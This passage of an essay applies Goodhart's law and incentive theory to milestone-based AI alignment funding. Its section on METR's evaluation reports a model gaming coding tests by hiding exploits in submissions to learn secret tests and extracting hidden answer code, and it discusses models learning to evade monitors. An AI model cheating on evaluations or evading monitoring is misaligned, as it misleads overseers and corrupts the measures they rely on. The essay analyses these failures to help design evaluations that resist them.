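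Suppose a researcher has 40 weeks to divide between raising a benchmark score and finding out why her method works, and the value of her work is the square root of the product of the weeks she spends on each. If she splits her time equally, the value is 20. If her next round of funding depends only on the score, so she spends 36 weeks raising it, the value is 12, although her score is higher. A fixed grant would avoid this loss, provided that she does useful work without the threat of losing her funding.

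Unlike the contract in the model, which pays for every extra point, a gate pays nothing more once a team is safely above the threshold, so the team can return to the unmeasured work. A team far below the threshold may give up on the milestone. Teams just short of it have the strongest reason to shift effort toward what is measured, so a manager should look most carefully at results that only just pass.

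Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs by how easy the work is to measure, so that one worker does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. An alignment funder could pay one team to build auditing tools under firm milestones and give another a fixed grant for theory. But theorists often learn from building things, and a theory team with no experiments of its own would depend on another team to test its ideas.

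The tension between a manager's aims and a researcher's wider interests also exists in ordinary ARPA programmes. Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) quotes IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, as saying there is "always a tension" between programme managers and academics.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for a 1975 remark about monetary policy, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it. Their basic model fits stage gates well because its regulator accepts anything that scores above a threshold.

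In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for luck. If luck and real differences between methods contribute equally to the variation in teams' benchmark scores, a team that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. This happens with any imperfect metric, even when nobody cheats, but testing the method again on new data can reduce the problem.

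Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what their designers allowed for. Ryan Greenblatt worries about a failure of this kind, in which auditing tools stop working on models that are good at keeping secrets.

Causal Goodhart happens when people act on something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models optimised against an imperfect reward model, suggests how this might happen. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and optimisation will then produce longer answers that are no better. A manager would make a similar mistake if she noticed that her best teams report many flaws in AI models and then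 required every team to report 20 a quarter.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure, as the cobra breeders did. A funded team may do this to pass a gate, and an AI system the team is testing may also exploit the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments probably didn't capture adversarial behaviour because the models weren't powerful enough, but warns that later systems might be.

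A manager can't tell from this list how much harm a tougher threshold will do. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the metric M as the sum of the real goal G and an error, and ask what happens to the average of G as the required score m rises. If G and the error both follow bell curves, and G varies more than the error, then for high thresholds:

Average G among those that pass ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

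Suppose real progress has a variance of 2, the error in the score has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Raising the bar by three points then yields about two points of real progress. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. But among projects that clear a very high bar, the score has almost no correlation with real progress, so a manager could use it to decide which projects pass but not to rank those that do.

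The result reverses if the error is occasionally enormous. In one example, very large errors also tend to accompany poor results, and the average of G falls towards zero as the threshold rises. For one error distribution, doubling an already high threshold cuts the average to about a quarter, so a stricter milestone selects worse projects. A funder would need to know how large the errors in an alignment benchmark can get. An exploit that reveals all the answers would produce a very large error.

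### When the AI system cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation whose result changed more than twentyfold depending on how such exploits were treated. The evaluation was meant to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

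METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

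| How METR scored runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several informative long tasks. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art.

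A time horizon measures capability, not alignment, but alignment teams often test the same kind of model. Suppose a team working on safeguards had promised that Sol would still have a time horizon of at least 24 hours with its safeguards switched on, and had obtained these numbers. It would have missed the milestone under METR's usual rule and passed under either of the others. Even an honest team could submit a result that its model had gamed. A funding agreement would therefore need to specify, before anyone runs the test, how to score cheating. It should also fix the prompts and task wording, since METR believes that both can affect how often a model cheats.

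The rate of detected cheating is also a poor measure of progress in reducing cheating. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Suppose a model cheats in 20 per cent of its runs and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those, so the detected rate is 18 per cent. That rate would fall to 9 per cent if training halved the cheating, but also if training left the cheating unchanged and taught the model to evade the monitor in half the runs it would previously have caught.

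In its guide for applicants to AI Forge, a programme of year-long university projects, DARPA warns that capable agents can "game" an evaluation once they learn that they are in a test environment. It also says that today's static benchmarks don't credibly predict how agents will perform in use. DARPA wants benchmarks that change, and tests that disturb a system while it is working. It also worries that automated explanations of a model's behaviour could be fluent but false. If a milestone required users to find such explanations helpful, a team could meet it by improving the prose without making the explanations more accurate.

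### Do funded teams game their milestones?

There is direct evidence that AI systems game tests, but the claim that alignment teams will game milestones to keep their grants is a prediction based on economic theory and on how people in other jobs have behaved. A lack of well-known cases wouldn't be reassuring, because the agencies publish few of their milestones and a team that gamed one would have little reason to admit it.

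According to the Good Science Project, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative funded AI research in the 1980s, when Washington expected most of the agency's spending to have clear, near-term value for the armed services. Researchers under that pressure have a reason to prepare an impressive demonstration, though that doesn't mean they prepared a misleading one.

ARPA-E's records are also ambiguous, because its managers often revised milestones. A team that asked for an easier target because the original was unrealistic might be telling the truth, or it might be doing weak work and trying to avoid being stopped. A team that expected harder targets after an easy success would have a reason to delay reporting a good result until the next quarter, or to ask for easy milestones at the start. Neither tactic involves false data, so an audit of the results wouldn't reveal it.

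### Proofs are harder to game

A machine-checked proof removes much of the opportunity to cheat. An AI system could pass a set of software tests with code that works only on those tests, but to satisfy a proof checker, it has to show that the code is correct in every case the specification covers. David Dalrymple made this argument in ARIA's interview about the Safeguarded AI pivot, saying that it made the feedback "much harder" to reward-hack, that is, to earn a high score without doing what the designer wanted.

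If a program fails on one input in 100,000, a thousand random tests would miss the fault about 99 per cent of the time, but an attacker could search for it deliberately. A valid proof would rule out such a fault, as long as the specification forbids that kind of failure.

A milestone that requires a formal proof can still be gamed if the specification is incomplete. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration of ARIA's tools. If the specification says only that no unauthorised message may get through, a firewall that blocks every message satisfies it, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. Adding a requirement that every authorised message must arrive excludes that firewall, but not one that takes an hour to deliver each message. Whoever writes the specification can keep adding requirements, but only for failures they have thought of.

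A team that writes its own specification can also choose one that is easy to prove. So before the team begins, the funder should ask outsiders to write the specification or to look for worthless programs that would satisfy it. This costs more than running the proof checker because it requires people who understand what the software is for.

Experts could probably agree on a useful specification for a firewall after some argument, but there is no accepted mathematical definition of an AI system without harmful hidden goals. A milestone that required a team to prove a theorem about some simplified definition would be very hard to game, because no one could fake the proof. It could still be arbitrary, since researchers might disagree about whether the definition has anything to do with real systems.

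### Looking for alignment's $100 per kilowatt-hour

Defenders of numerical targets can answer the complaint that such targets are arbitrary by pointing to ARPA-E's grid-storage programme, GRIDS, which required every funded project to show a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The battery example took its target from this programme. Azoulay and colleagues say the industry adopted the figure as a benchmark, and they cite as evidence a trade article about Eos Energy Storage, which was offering batteries below that price.

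ARPA-E presumably couldn't have shown that $100 was a better target than $105, but a round number was good enough. Everybody agreed that cheaper storage was better, and the agency had a plausible argument that a price around that level would transform the electricity industry. The number became more useful once companies adopted it, because it gave them a common target.

The GRIDS threshold was still gameable at the start because applicants had to supply a projected cost, which a team can lower by assuming a huge factory or cheap materials. A customer who later tries to buy the battery at that price will find out whether the assumptions were true, but no customer makes a similar check on a claim that an AI system has no hidden objectives.

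The closest equivalent in alignment may be the rate of a specific, serious error. Suppose a company's coding agent takes a million actions a day, and the company can tolerate one wrongful deletion of a customer's files a month. The highest acceptable rate is then about one in 30 million actions. This threshold comes from how the company uses the agent and how much harm the company will accept, so it isn't arbitrary.

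Such a low rate is hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent meets it, a team would need about 90 million test actions without a single deletion. If the team can run only 100,000 and sees no deletions, it can conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below about one in 33,000, and the agent might still delete files 30 times a day. A team that writes "no deletions in 100,000 actions" into its agreement has based the threshold on how many tests it can run. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in deployment.

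For researchers worried about an AI takeover, one failure might be too many, and they have no record of past failures from which to estimate a rate. Funders are still looking for measures even in better-defined areas. DARPA's guide treats creating common metrics for adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack) as itself a research challenge.

An alignment funder could try to create a benchmark by announcing one, as ARPA-E did. This might make researchers' work easier to compare, but their adoption of the benchmark wouldn't show that it measured safety. Researchers also have different goals for alignment. Manheim (2023) points out in *Building less-flawed metrics* that when committee members have incompatible goals, there may be no coherent metric that correlates positively with all of them. He thinks using an incoherent one is often worse than doing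 nothing. A programme that openly chose one of the competing ideals of alignment could set a more meaningful threshold than one that tried to satisfy everybody, though some researchers would consider its successes irrelevant.

### Making a milestone harder to game

A funder can keep the test secret so that a team has to prepare for the whole problem. But the team then gets less useful feedback and can't easily challenge an unfair test. Manheim lists secrecy among the main defences against gaming but warns that it can damage fairness and trust. Secrecy may also fail if the AI system being tested can look for the answers, as Sol did. The funder would have to keep the tests where the system can't reach them and replace them once teams have seen the results.

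Random selection lets a funder publish more of its tests in advance. Suppose it announces ten tests and draws three at the gate, and a team must pass all three. A team that has prepared for only five of the ten has about an 8 per cent chance of being able to pass all three. But a good team with a weakness on one test would fail 30 per cent of the time. The funder could allow one failure, though this would also help the team that had prepared for half the tests.

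An independent evaluator can stop a team from choosing a flattering way to score its own work. The evaluator must also be free to publish the result, and METR's evaluation of Sol shows that this is difficult to arrange. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

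A funder could give its evaluator the right to publish without the team's approval. If the work involves a company's models, the company might respond by giving the evaluator less access. This would be a serious loss, because METR thinks that without deep access to a company's internal systems, nobody can tell whether models are merely getting better at evading the company's monitoring. A funder may therefore have to choose between an evaluator with deep access and one that can publish freely.

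Changing the measure regularly gives researchers less time to exploit it, which is why DARPA wants dynamic benchmarks, but it also makes results harder to compare from year to year. Manheim also discusses choosing the metric after the work is done. Researchers then can't aim at the metric, but a manager could pick whichever one favoured a friend, and the approach conflicts with the advice to write stopping conditions in advance. A workable compromise is to agree on the question and the passing standard at the start, have an outsider write a sealed pool of tests, and draw from the pool only after the team has submitted its method.

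Finally, a funder can reduce the consequences of missing a milestone. This comes closest to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, and ARPA-E moved some way towards it by revising milestones often and ending few projects. The manager could respond to a missed target with a discussion and end only the projects that look hopeless. More bad projects would survive, but that may be worth accepting, since the example project is worth £2.52m under the lenient gate described earlier and £0.6m under the heavily gamed one. This comparison assumes that teams don't game the lenient gate, but a team with no other funding may see even a friendly review as a threat.
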